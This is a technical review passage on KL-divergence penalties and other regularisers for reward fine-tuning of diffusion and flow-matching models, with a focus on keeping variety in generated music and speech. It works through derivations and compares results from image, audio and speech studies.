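A diffusion model offers no cheap way to calculate the probability of a finished clip, so developers measure the divergence one denoising step at a time. When the sampler adds noise at each step, the next latent follows a Gaussian distribution. The network determines its mean $\mu$, and the noise schedule fixes its spread $s$. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the divergence is

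$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{2 s^2}$$

The trainer runs both networks on the same noisy latent and compares their predictions, which requires one extra pass through the frozen model per step. DPOK, an early policy-gradient method for image diffusion, and Flow-GRPO both use this kind of penalty. GRPO also clips each update, but clipping only limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch, so the model can still move far from the base over many small updates. The KL penalty is optional, and Liu and colleagues omit it from the basic objective in their survey of GRPO for generation.

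Averaged over the tuned model's own samples, the step penalties add up to the divergence between whole denoising paths. That total splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{finished clips}) + \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(\text{path, given the finished clip})$$

Neither part can be negative, so the path penalty is an upper bound on the divergence between finished clips. A small penalty guarantees that the outputs have stayed close to the base model's, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean that they have moved away. For example, a tuned model that produced the same clips in the same proportions, but fixed the melody a few denoising steps earlier, would have a positive penalty even though its outputs hadn't changed.

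The starting noise causes another departure from the simple formula. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, derive the best policy for each denoising step of a penalised image model. Multiplying these policies together shows that, if the distribution of starting noise stays fixed, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ shifts probability only among clips the base model could reach from the same starting noise. If each starting noise led the base model to a single style, the optimum would keep the styles at 70%, 25% and 5%. If the sampler added so much noise that the start no longer mattered, the formula for $p^*$ would hold exactly. Real samplers fall between these cases. An earlier method that Kang and colleagues discuss avoids this restriction by also training the distribution of starting noise.

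The penalty also weighs some steps far more than others. In *Resonate*, the text-to-audio study, $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean latent, and a noise level $a$ determines how much randomness the sampler adds. Substituting its update rule into the Gaussian formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{|\Delta t|}{2} \left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{a}{2}\right)^{2} \frac{1-t}{t}\; \lVert v_{\text{tuned}} - v_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

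where $v$ is the velocity that each network predicts. The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 1/9 at $t = 0.9$ and 9 at $t = 0.1$. The same change in velocity therefore costs 81 times less near the start of generation than near the end. If audio models, like image models, settle the main style in the early steps, the penalty is weakest exactly where the model chooses between guitar and techno. The added noise is also greatest there and washes out part of any early change, so the real imbalance is probably smaller than 81 to 1.

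### The anchor inside DPO and KTO

Diffusion-DPO has no separate penalty, but the base model and $\beta$ still appear in its loss. They come from solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{b(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Any model can be read as the optimum for some reward, and this equation gives that reward up to a constant. In a comparison of a better clip $w$ with a worse clip $l$ for the same prompt, the constant cancels. DPO assumes that the chance of preferring $w$ is a logistic function $S$ of the reward difference, and it trains the model directly on the preferences:

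$$L = -\log S\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p(w)}{b(w)} - \log \frac{p(l)}{b(l)}\right]\right)$$

Diffusion-DPO replaces each log-ratio with a measure of how much better the tuned network denoises than the base model, and it absorbs constants such as the number of steps into $\beta$.

The loss flattens as the expression in brackets grows, and a larger $\beta$ makes it flatten sooner. With $\beta = 1$, the better clip has a 90% chance of winning when the expression reaches 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression has to reach 22, so the model must move ten times as far from the base, in log-probability, for the same 90% chance.

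This anchor is weaker than an explicit penalty. When people label the pairs, their disagreements stop the bracket from growing without limit. An automatic scorer picks the same winner for a pair every time, so increasing the bracket always lowers the loss, and training would not settle at any finite distance from the base model. $\beta$ then mostly affects how fast the model moves away, and the number of training steps determines how far it goes. This applies to the models of Ziv and colleagues, who ranked their music pairs with automatic rewards. The loss also covers only the clips in the training pairs, so a style that appears in no pair has no direct protection, whereas an explicit penalty covers whatever the model currently generates.

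Diffusion-KTO uses the same log-ratio but doesn't need pairs. It compares each clip's value of $\beta \log(p/b)$ with a reference point estimated from the model's average divergence from the base. Training pushes the value above that point for clips labelled good and below it for clips labelled bad, and the push again fades once the value is far enough on the right side. In DRAGON, where the reward applies to a whole batch of clips, Bai and colleagues rely on not needing pairs.

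### The case that the penalty invites collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that developers have misread what the penalty does. They call a distribution diverse if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and find that the optimum $p^*$ often isn't diverse at the settings that language-model developers commonly use. On this view, a collapsed model may be the correct solution to the problem that its developers set. With $\beta = 0.001$ and equal base probabilities, for example, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. With equal rewards, any imbalance in the base model's probabilities remains.

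*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that it prevents collapse, because every output that the base model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be very small. In the table, a user at $\beta = 0.05$ would wait for about 1,600 clips to hear piano. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees more with GX-Chen and colleagues. It traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove, and concludes that $\beta$ needs careful tuning.

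A second dispute concerns the direction of the divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$, the usual penalty, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$, averages over the base model's clips instead, so it becomes very large when the tuned model abandons something that the base model often produced. Textbooks describe the reverse form as seeking a single mode and the forward form as covering all of them, which makes the forward KL look like an easy fix. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum too:

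$$p_{\text{fwd}}(x) = \frac{\beta\, b(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three styles at $\beta = 0.1$, this gives piano 14%, guitar 8% and harp 78%. The reverse KL gave 7%, 19% and 74%. The average reward is 1.41 in both cases, but the effective number of styles is 1.96 with the forward KL and 2.05 with the reverse. The forward penalty protects the base model's old favourite better, and the reverse penalty is kinder to the runner-up. Neither covers all three styles well, which supports their claim that the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps matter more than its direction. Forward KL does have one real advantage. A losing style's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ and not exponentially, so at $\beta = 0.05$ piano keeps 7% instead of 0.06%.

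Two papers on language models put more weight on the divergence. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call that choice a powerful tool for building diverse reasoning models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* blames the loss of variety on reverse KL, arguing that its mode-seeking behaviour reinforces the first good solution that training finds. The disagreement arises partly because the papers study different methods. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds a target distribution over a group of samples and approximately minimises the forward KL to that target. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a forward KL penalty added to a reward, and they prove that its gradient is in general not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so fitting a diverse target could work even where the penalty fails.

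Their own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimum becomes even. The developer chooses a threshold for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest base probability as an anchor $z$. It then replaces the reward of every good output $x$ with

$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + \beta \left(\log b(z) - \log b(x)\right)$$

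With a threshold of 1.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, guitar becomes the anchor and its reward stays at 1.2. Harp's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.36, and piano's stays at 1.0. The optimum is then 42% guitar, 42% harp and 16% piano. The even split between guitar and harp lowers the average original reward from 1.41 to 1.29.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory with a language model that earned a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually the one the base model favoured. Many MARA runs produced both about equally often. On open-ended chat questions, the results were mixed. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL. But diversity measured with embeddings, the closest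 counterpart to distances between CLAP embeddings, was 0.220 for the base model, 0.193 after GRPO and no higher than 0.193 with MARA. In drug design, MARA usually found more high-scoring molecules, but in one test they fell into 59 structurally separate groups instead of 67.

The published version of GX-Chen et al. (2026) has a broader title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, but its experiments are still on language and chemical models. The theory applies fairly well to diffusion because the formula for $p^*$ does not depend on how a model generates its output. The fixed starting noise and the uneven weighting of steps change the details, but the exponential remains.

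The remedy is much harder to transfer, because MARA needs the base model's log-probability for each output. A language model calculates this as it writes. A diffusion model with a noisy sampler can easily calculate only the log-probability of a denoising path, which depends mostly on the noise added along the way. The latent in Bai and colleagues' music model has about 59,000 numbers, so noise makes the log-probability of a single step vary with a standard deviation of about 170, or more than 1,000 over 40 steps. The difference MARA would have to detect between guitar and harp is $\log(0.25/0.05)$, or 1.6. Even an exact probability for the clip would not solve the problem, since a style's share depends on all the clips in it, not on how probable one recording is.

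Training also stops long before it reaches any optimum, so a model may keep more or less variety than $p^*$ has. In the test with two answers, the optimum preserves the base model's odds between them, yet nearly all the ordinary runs lost one answer completely. Unless the base model hardly ever wrote that answer, chance during training must have contributed to its loss.

### Image models with and without the penalty

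Kang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for diffusion. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, on an automatic aesthetic score and a predictor of human preference, and measured diversity as the mean distance between pairs of images. Without a penalty, DRaFT and ReFL, which follow the reward's gradient, reached high aesthetic scores, but diversity and fit to the prompt fell sharply. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, lost diversity quickly and never reached a comparable score.

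They then added the step-by-step KL penalty to DRaFT and DDPO and varied its weight, which gave a curve of reward against diversity for each method. Their method, SQDF, also has a KL penalty and mostly lay above both curves. They present these comparisons as plots, without an exact figure for the gain from the penalty alone.

Another experiment gives numerical results for methods that all use a KL penalty. The model could query the true aesthetic score only a limited number of times. DreamSim and LPIPS both measure the distance between images.

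| Method, all with a KL penalty | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap reach almost the same reward, but SEIKO's DreamSim diversity is 0.24 and SQDF's is 0.53. These are averages of three runs each, and SEIKO's runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that knowing an objective includes a penalty is little help in predicting how much variety survives. SEIKO's images also lost their connection to the prompts, as is clear from their scores on a separate preference model.

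Unlike the other methods, SQDF also discounts the reward at early denoising steps, multiplying its weight by 0.9 for each step that remains, while its training loss applies the full KL penalty throughout. Over 50 steps, this makes the penalty at the first step about 175 times stronger relative to the reward than it would be without the discount. Removing the discount gave a higher final aesthetic score but much lower diversity. This fits the idea that early steps decide what kind of image appears and that holding them close to the base model preserves variety. Kang and colleagues explain the discount differently, as a correction for the small influence of early steps and the poor reward estimates there.

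Their settings also show that a value of $\beta$ means little on its own. For SQDF, they used a weight of 2 with the aesthetic score, which runs to about 8, and 0.05 with the preference score, which stays below 1. For DRaFT, they chose 0.04 so that the penalty would be about as large as in SQDF.

### Penalties in text-to-audio and speech

*Resonate*, the clearest audio example, applied Flow-GRPO for 1,000 steps with $\beta = 0.04$ and groups of 24 clips. The reward was the probability that an audio language model would answer "yes" when asked whether a clip contained the sounds in the prompt. The evaluation measured this score with a different language model to reduce the risk of reward hacking, and it rose from 0.651 to 0.737. The CLAP score rose from 0.458 to 0.476 and predicted production quality from 5.92 to 6.06. Ten audio experts, rating only ten clips, scored overall quality at 3.86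 out of 5, compared with 3.44 before tuning.

The study did not measure diversity. It varied the reward model, the group size, the noise level and the training method, but not $\beta$. By the formula above, though, raising the noise level $a$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the penalty for the same change in velocity by 23%. The score fell slightly at 0.9, to 0.732, and *Resonate* warns that so much noise easily leads to reward hacking. The weaker penalty may have contributed, but more noise also changes how the model explores, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

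GRPO makes the penalty weight of $\beta = 0.04$ weaker than it looks, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If that deviation stayed fixed, a clip scoring one standard deviation above another with the same base probability would be $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely at the optimum. But the deviation shrinks as the clips in a group become more alike, and dividing by a smaller number has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. The penalty therefore weakens as the model loses variety. Whatever variety *Resonate* has kept is more likely due to the short training run than to the penalty.

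*Resonate* also compared GRPO with DPO at $\beta = 100$. DPO raised the language-model score only to 0.676 and changed predicted quality by at most 0.001. The two methods' $\beta$ values are not comparable, because DPO's multiplies differences in denoising error and GRPO's multiplies a divergence. The DPO model may have barely changed because its $\beta$ kept it too close to the base model. Without results at other values of $\beta$, it is hard to know how much of GRPO's advantage comes from the method itself.

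*FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tuned the flow-matching parts of two speech systems that imitate a voice from a short recording. The rewards were similarity to the speaker, correct words and predicted sound quality. On the Chinese test set, CosyVoice 3.0's speaker similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859, and from 0.777 to 0.804 on a second similarity model not used in training, while its character error rate rose from 1.20% to 1.26%. F5-TTS's similarity rose from 0.796 to 0.827, and its error rate fell from 1.81% to 1.55%. Ten native speakers per language preferred the tuned versions in paired comparisons.

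Their objective includes a KL term, but they don't give its weight, test its effect or measure diversity. Two other choices limit what the penalty can cover. They add noise and train at only two steps near the start of generation, and the remaining steps are deterministic. For a deterministic step, the KL divergence between the tuned and base models is either zero or infinite, so the penalty has to leave those steps out, although the updated weights change them too. They also turn off classifier-free guidance during training and turn it on again for use. Guidance with weight $w$ multiplies any change in the prompted estimate by $w$, and the penalty grows with the square of a change. With $w = 3$, the penalty for a change that affected only the prompted estimate would be nine times as large if they computed it with guidance on.

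Apart from DLPO's comparison of penalties for speech, none of these audio studies of diffusion and flow matching varies the KL penalty while holding everything else fixed. In the nearest equivalent, Jonason and colleagues trained their piano model, which is not a diffusion model, for 1,000 rounds with and without a penalty. The model's pieces converged even with the penalty.

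## Alternatives to a fixed KL penalty

The standard KL penalty compares the tuned model with a frozen copy of the base model, using only clips the tuned model currently generates, and gives every clip the same weight. Some developers instead anchor the model to its original training loss or to real data, and others vary the weight from clip to clip. Nearly all the evidence on variety comes from images, but one comparison of anchors uses speech.

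### The training loss as an anchor for speech

In *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) tuned WaveGrad 2, a text-to-speech diffusion model that generates the waveform directly, without a latent. The model had been trained on about 24 hours of one woman reading aloud. The reward was UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate speech from 1 to 5.

DLPO subtracts the model's original diffusion loss from the reward. For a clip $x_0$ that the model generated from text $c$, the shaped reward is

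$$R = \alpha\, r(x_0, c) - \beta\, \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert$$

where $x_t$ is the clip after the trainer has mixed in noise $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. In each round, the model generates a batch of clips and UTMOS scores them. The trainer then adds noise to each clip, measures the estimation error, and raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to a high $R$. One of the paper's printed formulas has a sign that would reward a larger error, but the text calls the term a penalty, as it is here.

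Chen and colleagues compared DLPO with four other methods. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on generated clips with the ordinary denoising loss, multiplied by each clip's reward. DDPO is a policy-gradient method with no anchor. DPOK adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term, while KLinR subtracts it from the reward. To check for reward hacking, Chen and colleagues also scored 200 unseen sentences with NISQA, a second predictor of speech quality, and measured word errors with a speech recogniser.

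| | UTMOS (the reward) | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 4.20 | 4.37 | – |
| Base model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| RWR | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9 |
| DDPO | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| KLinR | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3 |
| DPOK | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

The two methods without an anchor made the speech worse, and their clips became noisier as training went on. DLPO gained the most on both quality predictors. In a listening test of an earlier version, 11 people compared 20 pairs of clips and preferred DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the base model in 14%. Training on the diffusion loss alone raised UTMOS only to 3.16 and lowered NISQA to 3.45, so most of DLPO's gain came from the reward.

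It's less clear that the diffusion loss is a better anchor than KL. Chen and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ for all three penalised methods, but DLPO penalises the error in estimating noise, while the KL methods penalise the gap between two networks' estimates. The same $\beta$ can therefore be a strong penalty in one method and a weak one in another. DPOK might have matched DLPO at a different weight.

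The study did not measure variety, and DLPO's penalty gives little reason to expect that variety survived. The trainer computes the loss on the model's own clips, so after the first step neither the base model nor any real recording enters the calculation. If the tuned model reads a given sentence identically every time, the network can predict the clean clip from the text alone and find the added noise by subtraction, which brings the loss to zero. The penalty is therefore smallest for a model with no variety within a prompt. It does discourage clips that the current network denoises poorly, which probably explains why the speech stayed clean.

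A developer could check whether intonation and timing still vary by generating each test sentence 20 times before and after tuning and comparing how much the pitch curves and word durations differ within each set.

### Anchoring to recordings

Computing the same loss on real data turns it into a different kind of anchor. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) called this method DDRL and tested it on video and images in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*.

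The usual KL penalty compares the tuned and base models on noisy latents that the tuned model has reached. As tuning proceeds, those latents drift into regions where the base model had hardly any training, so its estimates there are unreliable. In one video run with $\beta$ set to 0.1, ten times the value otherwise used, the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the videos from later checkpoints.

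DDRL uses the forward KL, which averages over the data and not over the model's own outputs. A small example shows why this protects a style that the model is about to drop. Suppose half the workout tracks in the data are guitar and half are techno, and tuning pushes techno out of the model's output:

| Techno's share after tuning | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
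| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The reverse KL weights each style by how often the tuned model produces it, so a style that has almost vanished adds almost nothing to the penalty. When the model loses techno completely, the penalty is 0.69, only slightly higher than when techno is very rare. The forward KL weights each style by how common it is in the data. Techno makes up half the data, so its weight stays at one half however rarely the model generates it.

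Techno recordings keep appearing in the training batches. If the model has lost the ability to generate techno, it denoises them badly, and minimizing the loss moves it back toward generating techno. The recordings also provide examples that on-policy training often lacks, since a group of eight generated clips often contains no techno.

Each iteration takes one prompt and a matching item from the data. The model generates eight outputs for the prompt, and the trainer computes their advantages as in GRPO. The trainer then adds noise to the data item, computes the ordinary diffusion loss on it, and combines that loss with the reward update. Training doesn't need a frozen copy of the base model, which saves memory.

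A forward KL added to a plain reward has a different optimum from the usual penalty, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed. Ye and colleagues restore the usual optimum by transforming the reward:

$$J(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\, e^{-(r(x) - Z)/\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, p), \qquad Z = \beta \log \sum_x b(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the distribution of the data. The derivative of the objective with respect to $p(x)$ is $-e^{-(r(x)-Z)/\beta} + b(x)/p(x)$. It is zero for every clip when $p(x) = b(x)\, e^{(r(x)-Z)/\beta}$, and the definition of $Z$ makes these probabilities add up to one. The best model is therefore the same exponential reweighting as before, with the data in place of the base model. In theory, a model tuned with DDRL collapses just as sharply as one tuned with the usual penalty when $\beta$ is small.

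The algorithm used in the experiments omits the transformation to keep the reward scales comparable with other methods. This brings it closer to the plain forward KL penalty, which leaves lower-reward styles a larger share when $\beta$ is small. Omitting the transformation may therefore help variety, although the diffusion loss only approximates the forward KL.

In the main experiments, fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons between videos. When the smaller of two models generated video from text, DDRL raised the automatic reward from 0.408 to 0.604. DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, reached 0.715, but the researchers preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points (wins minus losses). Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty stayed at 0.408, and the researchers preferred DDRL by 6.7 points. DDRL was also preferred overall in every other test, though by smaller margins with the larger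 model.

The image experiment used only synthetic data from the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward was the accuracy of text inside the picture. DDRL raised it from 0.566 to 0.823, compared with 0.845 for Flow-GRPO, and voters preferred DDRL by 22.1 points. Ye and colleagues take its good scores on three other reward models as a sign that DDRL preserved diversity, but those models rate each image separately, so they can't detect repetition across images. The votes are strong evidence against reward hacking, but the main support for the claim about variety is the forward KL argument.

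For music, DDRL needs captioned recordings that the developer has the right to train on. A company with a licensed catalogue may have them, but someone tuning a downloaded model probably doesn't. Even in a large catalogue, most captions belong to a single recording, so the anchor gives the model only one example for most prompts. Variety within those prompts then survives only if the model generalises from similar captions. Using the full training set as the anchor would also pull the model back towards dull and badly recorded tracks, while using a polished selection would limit it to the variety in that selection.

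Synthetic clips avoid the licensing problem, and developers can generate many for each prompt. A set like the one Ziv and colleagues generated for their music preference pairs could serve as the anchor. Developers should preferably use little or no classifier-free guidance when generating it, since strong guidance would make the clips less varied.

Ye and colleagues also found that when a tuned model's diffusion loss rose by more than 10%, its outputs mostly showed reward hacking. An audio developer using any of the methods here could log this loss on held-out recordings as a simple warning sign.

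### Comparing finished outputs with the base model's

Before adopting a new anchor, a developer should know how much variety a larger $\beta$ would preserve. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* using RAM, an image-tuning method. RAM trains on the model's own samples, weights them by advantage, and penalises the squared difference between the tuned and base velocities. They raised the weight on that penalty in steps and, at each setting, measured diversity over 64 images per prompt from the first checkpoint that reached a fixed reward. If the models were compared at different rewards, a heavily penalised one may look more varied only because it has learned less.

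They also tested a different anchor, which compares finished outputs and not denoising steps. For each prompt, the base model supplies eight reference images. A new sample $x$ then receives an extra reward

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert^{b} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\, \lVert x - y \rVert^{b}$$

where the distances are between latents and $b$ is a power between 0 and 2. The first term is large when the sample is far from the tuned model's other samples, and the second lowers the reward when it is far from the base model's. The name comes from maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that this reward helps to reduce. A second version compares the means and covariances of embeddings, as FAD does. Both keep the velocity penalty and add the new reward to it.

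| Mean distance between images for one prompt | Object composition, reward 0.95 | Text in images, reward 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before tuning | 0.302 | 0.258 |
| RAM, smallest $\beta$ tested | 0.163 | 0.128 |
| RAM, largest $\beta$ that reached the reward | 0.184 | 0.192 |
| With the MMD reward | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| With the Fréchet reward | 0.199 | 0.213 |

Raising $\beta$ clearly helped, especially on the text task, but when it was too high, the model no longer reached the target in all three training runs. On the composition task, the best $\beta$ kept about 61% of the base model's diversity, and the MMD reward raised this to 66%. On the text task, the MMD reward's gain over a well-tuned $\beta$ was within the variation between runs, while the Fréchet version did better. The largest gain in the paper, 29%, came from a version whose extra reward only pushes images apart, so only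 the velocity penalty pulls the model towards the base model.

The MMD version looks easy to adapt to audio because it needs no encoder beyond the generator's own, but latent distance may be a poor measure for sound. Two copies of a drum loop, offset by half a beat, can have latents that are far apart even though a listener hears the same music. A model could then raise its reward by varying only where the loop starts. Distances between CLAP embeddings would be safer, though they can miss repeated melodies.

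### A penalty that depends on the reward

A fixed $\beta$ holds back a very good clip as firmly as a bad one. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, change this with a method called ADRPO. Its penalty weight for each sample is $\beta_0 - A$, where $A$ is the sample's reward minus the average for its prompt. For a flow-matching model, the loss is

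$$L = A\, \lVert v_\theta - u \rVert^2 + (\beta_0 - A)\, \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the velocity that leads to the generated sample, $v_\theta$ is the tuned network's velocity, and $v_{\text{base}}$ is the base network's. Fan and colleagues set $\beta_0 = 1$ and clipped $A$ to between −1 and 1. A sample with $A = 1$ pulls the network towards itself with no penalty at all. A sample with $A = -1$ pushes the network away while the penalty doubles, and an average sample contributes only the ordinary penalty.

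They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP score, the image counterpart of the CLAP score, and measured diversity as the mean distance between CLIP embeddings:

| | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.27 | 5.08 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 |
| Fixed penalty (ORW-CFM-W2) | 31.42 | 3.86 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 |

ADRPO gained the most reward and kept diversity at about the base model's level. With three random seeds, the standard errors on diversity are between 0.37 and 0.52, so its lead in diversity over DPO could easily be chance. Its lead over the fixed penalty is more convincing, but the adaptive weight may not explain all of it, because the two methods also treat poor samples differently. The fixed-penalty method can only give them less weight, while ADRPO pushes the model away from them.

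The formula seems risky for variety, since it weakens the penalty on the samples that a collapsing model would produce most often. But ADRPO has a safeguard that GRPO lacks, because it doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The guitar solo at 0.80 and the techno beat at 0.79 get advantages of 0.005 and −0.005, so the penalty stays near full strength for both. When a model's samples become alike, their rewards do too, so $A$ approaches zero and the penalty returns to $\beta_0$. Under GRPO's normalisation, the penalty would instead weaken relative to the reward.

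ADRPO is probably the easiest of these methods to try on audio, because it needs only a reward and the frozen base model. CLAP scores for music are around 0.3 and often differ by only a few hundredths, so with $\beta_0 = 1$ the weight would hardly change unless the developer scaled up the scores first. Fan and colleagues tested ADRPO on a model that answers questions about recordings. Its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for GRPO, but these figures don't measure variety in generated sound.

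### A penalty only where the reward is doubtful

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that only samples with misleading rewards need a penalty. To find them, it ranks each batch of images by the main reward and by two auxiliary reward models. A sample's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the main reward minus the average share it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but an average of 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.55, which suggests that its high score comes from a flaw in the main reward. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples with the highest uncertainty.

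The current model also replaces the frozen reference when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. This keeps the penalty from stopping progress but removes the lasting tie to the base model. Suppose every sample had a penalty and each stage of training reached its optimum. Each reset would then multiply in another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so two stages at $\beta = 0.2$ would be equivalent to one at 0.1, and four to one at 0.05. In the example with piano, guitar and harp, the effective number of styles would fall from 2.99 to 2.05 and then to 1.07.

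To protect variety, GARDO adds a separate term that multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using embeddings from the vision model DINOv3. Negative advantages stay as they are, so a poor image gains nothing from being unusual.

He and colleagues tested the parts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2,000 training steps for object composition and 600 for text in images. They measured diversity as the mean distance between images in a group.

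| | Composition score | Diversity | Text score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 21.84 | 0.58 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 | 0.93 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 21.73 | 0.86 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 0.91 | 19.89 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 0.92 | 21.60 |

The selective penalty and the moving reference recovered part of the lost diversity with almost no loss of reward. The diversity term recovered the rest, and on the composition task it raised diversity above its starting level. This makes sense because the uncertainty test is meant to detect reward hacking, and collapse can happen even when every reward is accurate. If the main and auxiliary reward models all score guitar slightly higher than techno, the test flags no guitar clips as uncertain, so the selective penalty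 doesn't stop the model from dropping techno.

Removing the division by the standard deviation helped slightly on its own. Without a penalty, it raised diversity from 15.60 to 15.91 on composition and from 18.15 to 19.37 on text.

GARDO's lead over the ordinary penalty is harder to judge. The GRPO run with a penalty had reached only 0.81 on composition when training stopped, and it might have lost more diversity on the way to 0.95. He and colleagues also write the diversity measure in terms of the same embeddings as the bonus. If both use the same encoder, the measure favours GARDO, and a second encoder would give a fairer test. On the composition task, GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, a predictor of human preference, compared with 9.70 for the base model and 10.17 for the penalised GRPO run, so the extra diversity didn't bring better images by that measure.

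In the paper's small test on artificial data, the base distribution had several high-reward clusters, one with a tenth of the others' density. Ordinary policy-gradient training barely raised the reward with a strong KL penalty and collapsed with a weak one. The diversity term recovered all the clusters, including the rare one. A KL penalty can't do this when the clusters have equal rewards, because it keeps the base model's proportions.

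For music, a developer tuning on a listener-preference model could use the CLAP score and Audiobox Aesthetics as the auxiliary models. Their different scales wouldn't matter because the method compares ranks. However, the auxiliary models need to make different mistakes from the main reward, and models trained on similar ratings may not. The diversity term needs an audio encoder in place of DINOv3. As printed, the term also multiplies positive advantages by cosine distances that are usually well below one, so training moves the model toward good samples less strongly than it moves it away from bad ones. Clips from one music prompt can be very close in CLAP's embedding space, so this imbalance could be severe unless the developer rescales the distances.

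### Distillation, fewer trained steps and different rewards

Distribution-matching distillation trains a fast, few-step generator to reproduce the output distribution of a slower teacher. DMDR, an image method, combines this distillation with reward tuning, so distillation holds the fast model near the teacher while the reward pulls it away. DMDR reports that the combination limits reward hacking but still reduces diversity somewhat. This reduction is unsurprising because the usual distillation loss approximates a reverse KL, which penalizes the fast model only slightly for styles it has already dropped.

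An audio version would need a good teacher and an extra network that keeps learning the fast model's current distribution, which adds memory and compute. Distillation can reduce variety by itself, so a developer would also need to measure diversity in a model distilled without the reward to tell which part of the training reduced it.

Hierarchical reward fine-tuning, the method in *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024), trains only some of the denoising steps. In image models, the early steps determine what kind of picture appears, so leaving them untrained should preserve much of the base model's variety. But the reward then can't change what those steps determine. If the early steps produce a poor melody, training the late steps may make the recording cleaner without improving the melody.

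Audio developers would first have to find out at which steps of generation the genre, melody and recording quality become fixed. One way is to generate a clip up to a given step, finish it several times from that point with fresh noise, and check which features differ between the results.

LOOP generates several samples per prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. For $k$ samples, the advantage is

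$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(r_i - \bar r\right)$$

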